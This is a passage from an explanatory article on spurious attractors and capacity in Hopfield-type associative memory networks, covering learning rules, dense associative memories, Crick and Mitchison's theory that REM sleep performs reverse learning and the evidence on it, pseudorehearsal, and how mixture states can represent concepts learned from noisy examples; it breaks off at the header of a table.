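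In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many ways of labelling P points such a plane can separate. If P is exactly twice the number of connections, it can separate half of all possible labellings. In a large network the proportion is close to 1 just below that number and close to 0 just above it, so the limit for random patterns is a load of 2. Elizabeth Gardner reached the same limit in 1987 by calculating how strongly the network can hold its patterns. Let κ be the weakest input that supports a correct value in any pattern, divided by the typical size of the input from an unrelated state. The largest possible κ satisfies

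1/α = (1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ)

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the probability of a value below κ. At κ = 0 the right-hand side is ½, which gives α = 2. The best κ is about 1.03 at a load of 0.5, 0.47 at a load of 1 and 0.19 at a load of 1.5.

Krauth and Mézard (1987), in *Learning algorithms with optimal stability in neural networks*, gave an algorithm that finds these best connections by repeatedly strengthening the pattern that the network holds most weakly. To compare the rules, they first reverse the patterns for which the neuron should be −1. The Hebb rule then points the neuron's connections towards the patterns' average, and the projection rule points them along the axis of a cone that has every pattern on its surface. The best rule points them along the axis of the narrowest cone that contains every pattern.

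Gardner's limit is based on the condition that every stored pattern is stable. Krauth and Mézard note that a good memory also needs wide basins. They call this a difficult problem and use the strength of the inputs as a workable substitute, which guarantees a small basin. In a network of 80 neurons storing 40 patterns, their strongest guarantee was that the network would correct an average of 3.3 wrong values (about 4% of the neurons) in one step, whichever neurons were wrong.

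The condition doesn't restrict any of the network's other states. If the patterns are orthogonal, the narrowest cone has the same axis as the Hebb rule's, apart from the small effect of leaving out self-connections. So in the ten-pattern example, three rules with capacities from 0.138 to 2 produce practically the same connections, and therefore the same mixtures. At loads above 1, the connections also have to be asymmetric, so the network may never settle.

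*Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (Blümel, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes a learning rule based on information theory that came close to the capacity limit of 2. During training, each neuron has two sources of information about its output: the input from the other neurons and the correct value from the pattern. Information is redundant if either source alone would provide it. In a Hebbian network of 500 neurons, this redundancy is high below the capacity and collapses above it, so Blümel and colleagues adjusted each neuron's connections to maximize it. Networks of 100 neurons trained this way reached a capacity of 1.59, and a search over related training goals raised it to 1.70.

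Redundancy may not be essential, since training each neuron's output only to carry as much information as possible about the correct value gave a capacity of 1.62. Blümel and colleagues argue that this works because it also raises redundancy. The capacity test starts the network exactly on a stored pattern, so it measures whether patterns are stable, not whether the network would settle into a spurious attractor. In a separate test with damaged patterns, tolerance to errors was almost zero above a load of about 0.8 for every learning method tested. In the upper half of the capacity range, the network can therefore recognise most stored patterns but not recall them from a damaged cue.

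### Neurons with graded outputs

Learning rules leave mixtures in place because two-valued neurons, which don't respond to small shifts in their input, are part of the cause. Noise removes mixtures by making the neurons' average response gradual. Neurons with gradual output might remove them without noise.

Roudi and Treves (2003), in *Disappearance of Spurious States in Analog Associative Memories*, tested this with threshold-linear neurons. These neurons are silent below a threshold, and above it their output rises in proportion to the input. This is closer to the firing rate of a real nerve cell than a two-valued output is. They kept a Hebbian learning rule and calculated whether equal mixtures of two or three patterns are stable when the patterns have two activity levels, three levels, or a continuous range of levels drawn from an exponential distribution.

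With three levels or a continuous range, they found no stable mixtures. With two levels, mixtures were stable only in a limited range of loads and only if a fairly large share of neurons was active in each pattern. Simulations matched these results. A network of 10,000 neurons with four stored patterns started in a state that resembled three of them equally. When the patterns had two levels, the network usually kept its resemblance to all three, but when they had three levels, it always settled on one. The results also held when each neuron was connected to only a few others.

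Roudi and Treves conclude that stable mixtures are almost a pathological feature of two-valued models, and they use this to question theories that attribute disordered speech in schizophrenia to spurious attractors. Earlier work by Treves had found that the spin-glass phase nearly disappears with threshold-linear neurons. Roudi and Treves's stability calculations cover equal mixtures of two and three patterns, so they leave open whether unequal mixtures are stable.

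Graded outputs do not remove mixture states if the response is too steep. Gayrard's *Mixed memories in Hopfield networks* cites Hopfield's 1984 result that the minima of a network with graded neurons correspond to those of the two-valued network and coincide with them, mixtures included, when the response becomes very steep.

### Steeper energy functions

Another approach changes the energy. Hopfield's energy is proportional to minus the sum of the squared overlaps. Krotov and Hopfield proposed replacing the square with a higher power n:

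E = −N × (m₁ⁿ + m₂ⁿ + … )

These networks are called dense associative memories. In the sum, a large overlap now counts for much more than many small ones, so the other patterns interfere less. According to Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues (2017), in *On a Model of Associative Memory with Huge Storage Capacity*, Krotov and Hopfield claimed that capacity grows like Nⁿ⁻¹ if small errors are acceptable. For a given pattern to be free of errors, the limit is

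Nⁿ⁻¹/(2 × (2n − 3)!! × ln N)

where (2n − 3)!! is the product of the odd numbers up to 2n − 3. Demircigil and colleagues proved this for a closely related network. For 100 neurons the formula gives about 11 patterns at n = 2 and about 7,200 at n = 4.

The extra capacity comes from extra connections. At n = 4, each connection joins four neurons instead of two, so a network of 100 neurons has 3.9 million connections instead of 4,950. In both cases the network stores about 0.2 pattern values per connection.

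Demircigil and colleagues also replaced the power with an exponential function, so capacity grows exponentially with the number of neurons. They proved that a large network of N neurons can keep almost 2^(N/2) random patterns stable, or about 10¹⁵ for 100 neurons. If those 100 neurons must also correct random errors in 20% of a cue's values in one round, the formula still allows about 15,000 patterns. Albanese, Alessandrelli and colleagues found the same trade-off in a variant of this network (*Yet another exponential Hopfield model*, 2025). Wider basins reduce the number of patterns, but that number still grows exponentially. In their simulation, 22 neurons held about 140,000 patterns almost perfectly. Since 22 neurons have 4.2 million possible states, roughly one state in 30 was a stored pattern. The simulation started on the patterns themselves, so it didn't test error correction, and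 patterns so close together leave little room for basins.

Mixtures also survive in dense memories. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) describes a dense memory below its capacity as working "as intended", which is true of the stored patterns. In these networks, each pattern's value at a neuron is weighted by the pattern's overlap with the network's state, raised to the power n − 1. In the majority vote of three patterns, the overlaps are all 1/2, so the patterns have equal weight and the majority still decides every neuron. *Mixed memories in Hopfield networks* proves that mixtures are minima of polynomial energies of any degree, provided the number of patterns does not grow too quickly with N.

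A steeper energy does make these mixtures harder to reach. With three stored patterns, the network recalls pattern 1 if

m₁ⁿ⁻¹ > m₂ⁿ⁻¹ + m₃ⁿ⁻¹

The earlier cue with overlaps of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 ends in a mixture at n = 2 but in pattern 1 at n = 4, because 0.5³ = 0.125 is more than 2 × 0.3³ = 0.054. The share of random starts that end in mixtures falls from 35% to about 6%. Mixtures also disappear earlier as the memory fills. The weakest input in a three-pattern mixture is (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹ times that in a pattern, so by the earlier noise argument mixtures become unstable at 1/4 of the load at which patterns do when n = 2, but at only 1/64 when n = 4. For 100 neurons and n = 4, mixtures become unstable at roughly 110 stored patterns, and the patterns themselves at 7,200.

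But the steeper energy also stabilizes some mixtures that are unstable in Hopfield's network. One is a state that matches two main patterns where they agree and the majority of seven others where those two differ. Its overlap is 1/2 with each main pattern and 5/32 with each of the seven. Where the two main patterns agree, they contribute 1 at n = 2, and the seven together can subtract up to 35/32, which is enough to flip a neuron. At n = 4 the main patterns contribute 0.25 and the seven can subtract only about 0.03, so the state is stable.

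Vague cues are a separate problem. Sumedha and Singh (2026), in *Free energy landscape of Dense Associative Memory*, calculated how the overlap with one pattern changes when all the others act as random noise. For every power n above 2, zero overlap is a stable minimum at every load, so a cue too far from a pattern moves away from it. At n = 4, their equations give a threshold overlap of about 0.36 if the interference has a standard deviation of 0.1, and about 0.68 if it is 0.32. Higher powers make recall more accurate but shrink the basin of attraction further. In Hopfield's network, the same approximation would let any small overlap grow at these noise levels. But it ignores the feedback that makes the real network fail at a load of 0.138, so it overstates that network's performance.

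With an exponential energy, chance differences between overlaps matter much more. Gayrard gives conditions for mixtures to be minima here too, but the overlaps must be very closely balanced. In a network of 10,000 neurons, the overlaps between a majority vote of three random patterns and each of those patterns typically differ by about 0.01, which the exponential turns into a factor of e¹⁰⁰ between their contributions to the energy.

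The exponential networks with real-valued neurons that Ramsauer and colleagues introduced have a different kind of unintended state, an average of similar patterns. If all the patterns have the same length, the network's energy minima are the peaks of a sum of bell curves, one centred on each pattern. Each curve has a standard deviation of 1/√β, where β sets how steep the energy is. Two equal bell curves merge into a single peak halfway between them if their centres are less than two standard deviations apart. For patterns of +1s and −1s, this happens if they differ at fewer than 1/β neurons. The network then settles on the midpoint and cannot recall either pattern. An even blend of two patterns is unstable in Hopfield's network but stable here because a neuron can take the value 0.

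Raising β separates the two patterns, but each peak is still shifted slightly towards the other pattern. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (2025) notes that with an exponential energy and any finite β, none of the minima is exactly a stored pattern. The paper studies replacing each bell curve with an inverted parabola that is zero beyond a fixed distance. A pattern with no close neighbours is then an exact minimum. Where several parabolas overlap, a new minimum can form at the average of their patterns, and the patterns themselves can remain minima.

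These new minima are averages of patterns that lie close together, whereas Hopfield's mixtures combine patterns that may have nothing in common. This is a better distinction than the paper's, which is that classical spurious memories appear only when a network is over capacity. That isn't true of mixtures, which need only three patterns and become unstable as the memory fills.

### Small overlaps that raise capacity

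A network recalling one pattern also has small overlaps with all the others, sometimes called "spurious overlaps". In Hopfield's network they cause the interference that limits capacity. Benedetti, Brunel and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical increase of capacity due to spurious overlaps in attractor networks*, found that they can increase capacity in a more realistic model. Its neurons have graded firing rates and sparse connections, its old memories gradually fade, and its learning rule is based on recordings in living animals.

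The difference lies in how a connection changes with the activity of the neuron that receives it. In Hopfield's rule, this effect averages to zero over the stored patterns, so the small overlaps add random noise to the inputs but do not change their mean. In the rule fitted to recordings, the average is negative. Each overlap is tiny, but together they lower the mean input to every neuron by an amount that does not vanish as the network grows.

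This helps because most neurons should be nearly silent during recall. The lower input keeps them below their threshold, while the neurons in the memory receive enough input to stay active. In the theory, 3–5% of the neurons firing at more than half the maximum rate should be quiet. When Benedetti and colleagues removed the effect of the small overlaps from their equations, this share rose to 20–25%, which added noise and sharply reduced capacity. Simulations of 300,000 neurons matched the full theory.

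Spurious overlaps are not attractors, so the result is not evidence that spurious attractors are useful. The model also typically fails in a different way from Hopfield's. When a memory is too old to recall, the network goes to the most recently stored memory instead, which is an intended state but the wrong one.

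## Do we dream in order to unlearn?

In July 1983 *Nature* published the unlearning paper by Hopfield and colleagues together with *The function of dream sleep*, in which Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison proposed that the brain does something similar every night. They argued that during rapid eye movement (REM) sleep the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, weakens unwanted patterns of activity that growth and learning have left behind, and they summed this up as "We dream in order to forget." In REM sleep the eyes dart about under closed lids, many muscles go slack and the brain's electrical activity looks much as it does in waking. People woken from it often report vivid dreams.

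The idea had precedents. *The Narrative of Dream Reports* (Blagrove, 1989), a doctoral thesis that examines the theory at length, cites a writer named Robert, who in 1886 described dreams as the excretion of pathological thoughts. It also quotes the philosopher David Hartley, who thought dreams stopped accidental associations from hardening into madness. Crick and Mitchison added a mechanism from the theory of associative networks.

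### The argument step by step

Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. The cortex stores an association by adjusting many connections, and each connection contributes to many associations. Memories therefore lie on top of one another, as they do in a Hopfield network.
2. Such networks misbehave if they store too many patterns, or patterns that overlap too much.
3. Genes cannot specify the wiring of the cortex exactly. Connections form in a partly random way and experience refines them, so unwanted patterns of activity, which the paper calls parasitic modes, are unavoidable.
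4. A good way to find these modes would be to cut the network off from its usual inputs and outputs and stimulate it at random. The activity that noise sets off most easily would then appear.
5. REM sleep meets these conditions. The brain is largely isolated from the senses and the muscles, and bursts of activity from the brain stem, known as PGO waves, stimulate the forebrain in a fairly unspecific way.
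6. During REM sleep, learning runs in reverse. Where waking experience would strengthen a connection, the same activity now weakens it.

The first four steps come from theory and the fifth from physiology. Crick and Mitchison had no direct evidence for the sixth, which they presented as a postulate.

They expected an overloaded network to fail in three ways. It might produce far-fetched associations ("fantasy"), settle into the same few states whatever the input ("obsession"), or respond to signals that should evoke nothing ("hallucination"). Only the first clearly involves spurious attractors, such as "Walter, grey". An obsession can be a genuine memory whose basin of attraction has grown too wide. Hallucination is harder to model with a Hopfield network, because at zero temperature the network has no neutral state, so any input, including noise, leads to some attractor, however few patterns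 the network stores.

Several observations made the proposal attractive. Newborns may spend eight hours a day in REM sleep, and probably spend even more in the last months before birth, while adults spend one and a half to two hours a night. Researchers had found REM sleep in every live-bearing mammal they had examined. Animals that lose REM sleep for a night or more usually get extra on later nights. People forget nearly all their dreams, which suggested to Crick and Mitchison that the function lies in the unconscious process rather than in the few dreams people recall. Reverse learning would also explain the forgetting, since each dream would weaken its own trace. Crick and Mitchison suggested that trying to remember one's dreams might therefore be a bad idea.

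These observations indicate that REM sleep does something useful, but most of them would fit other functions equally well. The long REM sleep of babies is hard to explain with a theory about crowded memories, because babies have the fewest memories. Crick and Mitchison relied here on step 3, in which the rapid and partly random growth of connections before and after birth produces parasitic modes unrelated to learning. Blagrove objects that this merges two problems, runaway activity in a circuit that excites itself and mixtures of stored patterns. The simulations by Hopfield and colleagues dealt only with the mixtures. Blagrove also cites evidence that inhibition between nerve cells develops early, which would reduce the need for a special process to calm the young brain.

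Crick and Mitchison thought that a complete failure of the process would cause such severe disturbances, with almost perpetual obsession or false associations, that natural selection would remove it. A partial failure might produce hallucinations, delusions and obsessions, similar to some forms of schizophrenia. According to Discover, they admitted that the theory would be very hard to test.

Hopfield's group had independently thought of reverse learning, though not of its link to dreams. Crick and Mitchison learned of this only after submitting their paper. They then repeated the simulations, confirmed the main conclusions and revised their text. They noticed that each round of unlearning was only about 1% as strong as the original learning and that the improvement took several hundred rounds. The changes in REM sleep might likewise be tiny for each burst from the brain stem and add up over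 many bursts and many nights. If so, an experiment covering a single night might find almost nothing.

### A narrower claim

*Dream Dynamics* (1997), a book chapter that reviews simulations of the theory, reports that Crick and Mitchison replaced their slogan in 1986 with a weaker one, "We dream to reduce fantasy and obsession". The old slogan suggested that sleep clears out the day's unwanted memories, whereas the new one names two faults in how a network recalls. Reducing fantasy and reducing obsession match the two effects that Hopfield and colleagues had found, which were fewer spurious states and more even access to the stored memories, respectively.

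The new version of the theory also relied less on spurious attractors. If REM sleep mainly reduces obsession, its targets include real memories that come to mind too easily.

Crick later put more emphasis on size, saying in 1988 that the function of REM sleep was to let the cortex be smaller. He expected a brain without it to mix things up, which he didn't consider entirely bad, because imagination also depends on connecting different things with something in common. He thought someone with too much REM sleep would be rather prosaic, and that if the process went on too long it would begin to wipe out everything. His 1995 review with Mitchison, *REM sleep and neural nets*, still presented reverse learning as a hypothesis.

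Simulations support Crick's warning about going too far. The mathematician George Christos let a network with five stored memories dream repeatedly at a strength of 1%. According to *Dream Dynamics*, roughly the first fifty dreams reduced the share of spurious memories, as the theory predicts. The share then rose, and by five hundred dreams the network responded to every input with a false memory. This agrees with the rough limit of P/ε rounds, which is 500 here.

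Christos then made the simulation more lifelike by alternating periods of learning with periods of dreaming. The network kept working long after it had received more memories than it could have held at once, because older memories went through more dreams and faded. But it could hold only three or four memories at a time instead of twenty, and it recalled even those unreliably.

That result is much worse than the fourfold gain in capacity that Benedetti and colleagues found, because the timing differed. Their networks learned a fixed set of patterns and then unlearned once, so the experimenter could stop at the best point. A brain has no such point because it keeps learning and its memories differ in age. An amount of unlearning that suits last week's memories may be too much for last year's. The brain might solve this in some way that Christos's network did not, for example by strengthening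 useful memories during the day, as *Dream Dynamics* suggests. But the simulations give no reason to think that unlearning alone would let a cortex be smaller.

### Life without REM sleep

If REM sleep keeps memories from interfering with one another, people who lose it should start mixing up their memories. Some antidepressants suppress REM sleep, and a few abolish it. *REM sleep function* (Siegel, 2023) cites a study in which monoamine oxidase inhibitors, an older class of antidepressant, eliminated REM sleep for 14 to 40 nights with no harmful psychological or cognitive effects. Brain injuries can suppress REM sleep for longer. In 1984, Peretz Lavie and colleagues described a man who had almost no REM sleep after a shrapnel wound to the brain stem but had gone on to complete law school.

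A defender of the theory could reply that a few weeks may be too short for the damage to show, since the theory doesn't specify how fast it should build up. The patients' doctors were also looking for general decline, while the theory predicts more false associations, which nobody counted. The man with the shrapnel wound is harder to explain, because he had lived with the injury for years. The defender would have to suppose that his unlearning continued without the usual outward signs of REM sleep, or that an adult brain has so much spare capacity that it hardly needs unlearning. Either assumption makes the theory harder to refute.

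Crick and Mitchison found support for their theory in the echidna, an egg-laying mammal with an unusually large frontal cortex. In the 1980s researchers believed that the echidna had no REM sleep, and Crick and Mitchison inferred that an animal that can't unlearn needs a bigger cortex to keep its memories apart. Blagrove notes that the neuroscientist Jonathan Winson used the same fact to argue the opposite, that the echidna needs a large cortex to connect its memories, which other mammals do in REM sleep.

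The claim that echidnas lack REM sleep has not held up. Siegel and colleagues recorded from the echidna brain stem in the 1990s and found bursts of firing like those of REM sleep, mixed with the electrical signs of non-REM sleep. They also found that the related platypus has about 14 hours of REM sleep a day, more than any other mammal. Blagrove cites a report that the platypus has an even larger neocortex than the echidna in proportion to its brain, although the theory implies that an animal with so much REM sleep could manage with a small one.

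Dolphins and whales fit the theory better, since they have very large brains and no REM sleep. But across mammals, Siegel finds no strong relation between the amount of sleep and brain size, whether absolute or relative to the body. The baboon and the guinea pig have the same amount of REM sleep. Siegel suggests that REM sleep rewarms the brain after non-REM sleep cools it. Across egg-laying mammals, marsupials, placental mammals and birds, a group's average body temperature correlates with its hours of REM sleep (r = −0.975), and the coldest group has the most. Four data points are little evidence for a mechanism, but the relation fits the platypus and the unlearning theory does not.

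### Are dreams made of mixed memories?

Crick and Mitchison saw a resemblance between spurious states and the composite images of dreams, such as a person with one friend's face and another friend's walk. Psychologists call this condensation, and it is much like "Walter, grey". But such images are uncommon, occurring in less than 10% of dream reports in a survey Blagrove cites.

Most of what a dream contains is correct, such as a chair in its usual place. Blagrove asks whether reverse learning would weaken these valid associations too, and doubts that random stimulation would excite parasitic memories more often than real ones. The mathematics of unlearning partly resolves these doubts. In a large network that stores three random patterns, most rounds of unlearning weaken something the network should keep, yet the mixtures disappear before the stored patterns do. Reverse learning therefore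 doesn't have to target the bad memories, and it would produce dreams full of valid material.

Blagrove's other objection is stronger. Each round of the 1983 procedure begins from a fresh random state, whereas a dream is a story in which each scene grows out of the last. If bizarre images come from this progression and not from random stimulation, the network results no longer apply. Crick and Mitchison denied in 1986 that their theory needed narrative. Osame and Renato Kinouchi offered a more interesting reply in 2002, with a Hopfield network that unlearns while it runs. The network weakens its current state until it can no longer stay there, then moves to a related one, which produces a chain of associated states something like a story. In their simulations, strong memories became less dominant and the network recovered the others more easily.

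The sleeping brain is also less isolated than supposed. In a 1963 experiment by Ralph Berger, which Blagrove describes, experimenters played first names to sleepers. The names entered the dreams at a suitable point in the story, most often through similar-sounding words. The distortion in these cases came from ordinary dreaming about a sound the sleeper had heard, not from random bursts in the brain stem.

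Dreams depend less on REM sleep than the 1983 paper supposed. In a double-blind study, *Dreaming without REM sleep* (2012), Oudiette, Dealberto and colleagues gave 11 healthy young men either the antidepressant clomipramine or a placebo in the evening and woke them every hour. The drug cut REM sleep by 81% on average but had no substantial effect on the length, complexity or bizarreness of the dreams the men reported. Strange dreams are therefore poor evidence for a process specific to REM sleep. The process could still exist, since the theory is about activity that people mostly don't remember.

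### Does REM sleep strengthen memories instead?

The main rival view is that sleep consolidates new memories, making them stronger and more durable. Stickgold, Hobson and colleagues (2001) concluded in *Sleep, Learning, and Dreams* that the evidence supports a role for sleep in consolidating a range of learning and memory tasks. In the same issue of *Science*, Siegel argued that the evidence for REM sleep in particular was weak and contradictory. Depriving animals of REM sleep stresses them, and keeping people awake gives them hours of new experience that can interfere with what they have just learned.

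Later experimenters avoided most of these problems by switching specific nerve cells on or off in sleeping mice. In 2016 Richard Boyce and colleagues used light to silence cells in the medial septum. This brain region drives the theta rhythm, a regular wave of activity during REM sleep in the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories of places and events. Silencing the cells weakened the rhythm without waking the mice. When they did this only during REM sleep in the hours after learning, the mice later failed to notice that a familiar object had moved, and showed less fear in a place where they had received a shock. Silencing the same cells for a similar length of time outside REM sleep had no effect.

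This is good evidence that something in REM sleep helps recall, but it does not show which of the two theories is right. If unlearning removes interference, blocking unlearning should also make recall worse.

The closest result to active forgetting came from Shuntaro Izawa and colleagues in 2019. They studied cells in the mouse hypothalamus that produce melanin-concentrating hormone (MCH) and send connections to the hippocampus. About 53% of these cells were active in REM sleep, 35% in waking and 12% in both. Activating the cells made the mice worse at remembering objects and places. Inhibiting them during REM sleep improved memory, but inhibiting them during waking or non-REM sleep did not.

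Izawa's experiment shows that a process in REM sleep makes mice forget what they have just learned, which in a network would be a stored pattern, not a parasitic mode. Crick and Mitchison's theory implies that blocking reverse learning should eventually harm recall, because parasitic modes would accumulate, but blocking this process improved recall. The result could still fit the theory if each round of unlearning also weakens real memories a little, since testing a single new memory would reveal that loss but not the slower benefit. However, the known mechanism is that MCH cells increase the inhibition of hippocampal neurons, and the experiment did not show connections changing according to a reversed learning rule.

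Work on synapses, the connections between nerve cells, comes closer to the predicted mechanism. Many synapses sit on small projections called dendritic spines, which researchers can photograph repeatedly in a living mouse. In 2017 Wei Li and colleagues found that REM sleep removes some of the spines that grow in the motor cortex during development and after the mouse learns a new movement, which makes it easier for new spines to form later. REM sleep also strengthened and preserved other new spines, which were important for improving the movement. Calcium spikes, electrical events in the cells' branches during REM sleep, contributed to both effects.

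In 2020, Yanmei Zhou and colleagues extended the finding to spine losses caused by experience. They closed one eye in some one-month-old mice, which eliminated spines in the visual cortex, and taught others to associate a tone with a shock, which eliminated spines in the frontal association cortex. Depriving the mice of REM sleep significantly reduced the loss, as did blocking the calcium spikes.

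A 2022 study by Mattia Aime and colleagues suggests that REM sleep can strengthen synapses instead. During REM sleep in mice, the branches of cells in the prefrontal cortex are active while the cell bodies are mostly quiet. When the experimenters suppressed the branches' activity, the mice could no longer tell a dangerous sound from a safe one, and their synapses did not change as they normally would. Releasing the cell bodies from inhibition strengthened synapses and made the mice better at telling the sounds apart. Crick and Mitchison also thought REM sleep helped keep similar memories apart, but they expected it to do so by weakening synapses.

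### Weaker synapses and missing attractors

The loss of spines supports the claim that some synapses shrink or disappear during REM sleep. It does not confirm that we unlearn in our sleep, because whether spurious attractors disappear too depends on which synapses change.

If sleep weakened every connection in a Hopfield network by 20%, no input would change sign, so at zero temperature all the attractors would stay the same, including the spurious ones. Deleting connections at random does little better. In a large network that stores three patterns, deleting half of them roughly halves each input but reverses almost none, so the patterns and their mixtures survive. Removing only the newest connections would erase recent memories and leave every mixture of older ones.

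Unlearning works because the change in each connection depends on the states the network reaches while it runs freely. To show that REM sleep causes unlearning, an experimenter would have to record which cells are active together during REM sleep and find that the synapses between those cells weaken. To show that this removes spurious attractors, the experimenter would also have to identify a recurring pattern of activity that corresponds to nothing the animal has experienced, and show that it becomes rarer after normal REM sleep but not after REM sleep in which synapses cannot change. None of the mouse studies did either of these things.

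In 2000, Gina Poe and colleagues found a possible mechanism for the reversal. Whether a synapse in the hippocampus grows stronger or weaker can depend on when in the theta rhythm a cell fires. In rats, they recorded cells that fired in particular places, first in waking and then in REM sleep. In REM sleep, cells for familiar places shifted to the opposite phase of the rhythm, while cells for new places did not. The shift developed over several days. Poe and colleagues suggested that REM sleep strengthens recent memories in the hippocampus and weakens older ones. This is the nearest thing to step 6 of Crick and Mitchison's argument, in which activity that would have strengthened synapses in waking weakens them instead. But REM sleep seems here to weaken accurate memories of familiar places.

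Human false memories offer another test, since a mixture is a false memory made from true ones. In a standard experiment, people study a list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", and many later remember "sleep", which was not on the list. If sleep removed mixtures, it should reduce such errors. Jessica Payne and colleagues found in 2009 that a night's sleep increased both true and false recall compared with a day awake. But in a recognition test the same year, Kimberly Fenn and colleagues found that people who had slept accepted fewer words they had never studied. Recall requires people to produce the words, while recognition requires them only to judge words they are shown. Neither study isolated REM sleep, and together they give the unlearning theory no clear support.

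### Sleep as rehearsal

Other theories accept that the sleeping brain runs freely and revisits its own states, but hold that it learns these states instead of unlearning them. *Sleep as temporary brain dissociation* contrasts Crick and Mitchison's selective forgetting with Geszti and Pázmándi's view that dreams are a form of relearning. Blagrove reports a 1985 proposal by Clark, Rafelski and Winston that non-REM sleep removes unimportant experiences, while in REM sleep the brain learns rather than unlearns, with more random noise. They expected the noise to help it form new associations.

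Noise could also help, because in a network with few patterns, a moderate temperature makes mixtures unstable but leaves the patterns stable. A network that ran at such a temperature and learned from the states it reached would therefore mostly reinforce real memories. Obsession would still be a problem, because the memories the network reached most often would be strengthened most and become even easier to reach.

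Pseudorehearsal, which Anthony Robins developed in the 1990s, is the most explicit of these alternatives. It starts from a different fault of neural networks. When a network learns new items by correcting its errors, it adjusts connections that older items depend on, and it can lose the old items almost at once. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Training on old and new items together prevents it, but then something has to keep a full copy of the old items. Pseudorehearsal does without the copy:

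1. Before the new learning, start the network from a random state and let it settle.
2. Keep the state it reaches as a stand-in for what the network already knows, and repeat until there are enough of them.
3. Train the network on the new items mixed with these stand-ins.

Pseudorehearsal starts with the same step as unlearning, and neither method needs a list of the stored patterns. Unlearning weakens the state that the network reaches, after the new items are in place, to remove unwanted associations, while pseudorehearsal protects that state as the new items go in so that old ones aren't lost.

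Pseudorehearsal depends on the learning rule as well as the sign of the change. With the plain Hebb rule, relearning a state would deepen its energy valley each time, and the widest valleys would grow fastest. Pseudorehearsal needs a rule that changes connections only where a neuron's input fails to support the correct value. A stand-in is already stable when the network generates it, so learning it changes little until the new items begin to disturb it.

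Robins and Simon McCallum compared the two methods as theories of sleep in 1999, using Hopfield-type networks. They argued that any brain-like system that keeps learning needs some sleep-like process to consolidate new memories, and that pseudorehearsal agreed better with the psychological, evolutionary and neurophysiological evidence. Much of their case concerned the hippocampus, which many neuroscientists think stores new experiences quickly and passes them to the cortex during sleep. Pseudorehearsal needs a second system like this to supply the new items while the cortex rehearses the old ones. In the unlearning account, the new memories are already in the cortex, and the hippocampus has no particular role.

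Pseudorehearsal is also consistent with Boyce's finding that disturbing REM sleep soon after learning makes a mouse lose the new memory, although any theory of consolidation would predict that. It fits less well with Izawa's finding that certain cells cause forgetting. The network can still hold only a limited number of old and new items together, so pseudorehearsal does not explain how a crowded memory avoids confusion, which was Crick and Mitchison's original question.

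Pseudorehearsal can protect spurious attractors, because it preserves whatever the network settles into. In a large network with three random patterns, about 35% of random starts end in mixtures, so about a third of the stand-ins would be states that were never stored. These mixtures are still of some use, because each has an overlap of 1/2 with each of its three patterns, and a network that keeps the mixture stable also keeps some of what it learned about all three.

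## Are unintended attractors always errors, and can they be recognised?

A mixture is a passable substitute for the stored patterns in pseudorehearsal because it resembles each of the patterns it combines. If those patterns are imperfect copies of an original the designer never had, the mixture can be closer to that original than any of them.

### Three noisy examples of a concept

In *Generalization in a Hopfield network*, Fontanari (1990) studied a network that has to learn concepts from examples alone. A concept is a pattern that the network never receives, and in the simplest version each example is a copy of the concept with some values flipped at random. Fontanari calculated the minimum number of examples the network needs before it begins to represent the concepts, and found that mixture states are crucial to creating these representations.

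Suppose a large network stores three examples of one concept, and each matches the concept at 80% of neurons. The majority vote is right wherever at least two of the three examples are right, which happens with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

The vote therefore matches the concept at 89.6% of neurons, better than any of the examples. It is also a more robust attractor than a vote of unrelated patterns. Two examples of the same concept have an overlap of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and this shared part strengthens the vote while it weakens the examples:

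| State | Match with the concept | Weakest input | Energy per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three unrelated patterns | – | 1.00 | −0.500 |
| Majority vote of three unrelated patterns | – | 0.50 | −0.375 |
| One of three examples | 80% | 0.28 | −0.630 |
| Majority vote of the three examples | 89.6% | 0.68 | −0.694 |

The vote is the deepest minimum whenever the overlap between examples is above 0.2, which means the examples match their concept at more than about 72% of neurons.

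If we start this network from an example it has never received, that example has an overlap of 0.36 with each of the three stored ones, so they pull equally and the network settles on their majority vote. The new example differs from the concept in 20% of its values, and the final state differs in 10.4%. A designer who wanted the nearest stored example would count this run as a failure, but one who wanted the concept would count it as a success.

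With a fourth example of the same quality, the stored examples stop being attractors. Each example differs from all three of the others at about 11% of neurons, and the others' combined pull of 3 × 0.36 = 1.08 is just enough to flip those neurons.

### How many examples it takes

A network that stores many concepts needs more examples, because examples of the other concepts interfere. Miranda (1991), in *Generalization in the Hopfield model*, found in simulations that the network learns the concepts only after a critical number of noisy examples. Beyond that number, the error falls as a power of the number of examples.

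Agliari, Alemanno and colleagues (2021), in *The emergence of a concept in shallow neural networks*, traced how the energy landscape changes as the number of examples grows. With few examples, each one has its own minimum, which they compare to overfitting. Past a first threshold, deeper minima appear that lie closer to the concept than to any example, while the examples remain as shallower minima. At a second, critical number, the basins of all the examples of a concept merge into one around the concept. Both thresholds rise as the examples get noisier.

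Agliari and colleagues found the same first threshold in restricted Boltzmann machines as in the Hopfield network. A restricted Boltzmann machine has a visible layer of neurons, which holds the data, and a hidden layer, with connections only between the layers. The researchers trained these machines on noisy examples labelled by concept, whereas the Hopfield network had received the examples unsorted. Each concept had its own hidden neuron as a label. The researchers then switched on the hidden neuron for one concept and let the machine generate a matching pattern. The pattern was closer to the training examples than to the concept below the threshold, and closer to the concept above it.

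McAlister and colleagues call such an attractor a prototype, after the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work on how people learn categories. In their 2024 analysis, an example that disagrees with the prototype at a fraction p of neurons supports it (1 − 2p)² times as strongly as an exact copy would. At p = 0.2, a hundred examples support the prototype as strongly as 36 exact copies. In one of their simulations, a network of 250 neurons stored examples of one prototype and up to 1,000 unrelated random patterns, about thirty times its capacity. Given enough examples, the state it recalled most often was still almost identical to the prototype.

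The noise calculation for stored patterns extends to this case. Suppose a network of 256 neurons stores 20 concepts through examples that match them at 80% of neurons, and starts exactly on a concept. The interference now comes from chance errors that the concept's own examples share and from the pull of examples of other concepts. The third column shows how many neurons should flip at the first update. The last describes what McAlister's group found in simulations of such networks, in a paper on recognising attractors that we return to below.

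| Examples per concept | Load, counting examples | Expected wrong neurons out of 256 | Concept in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
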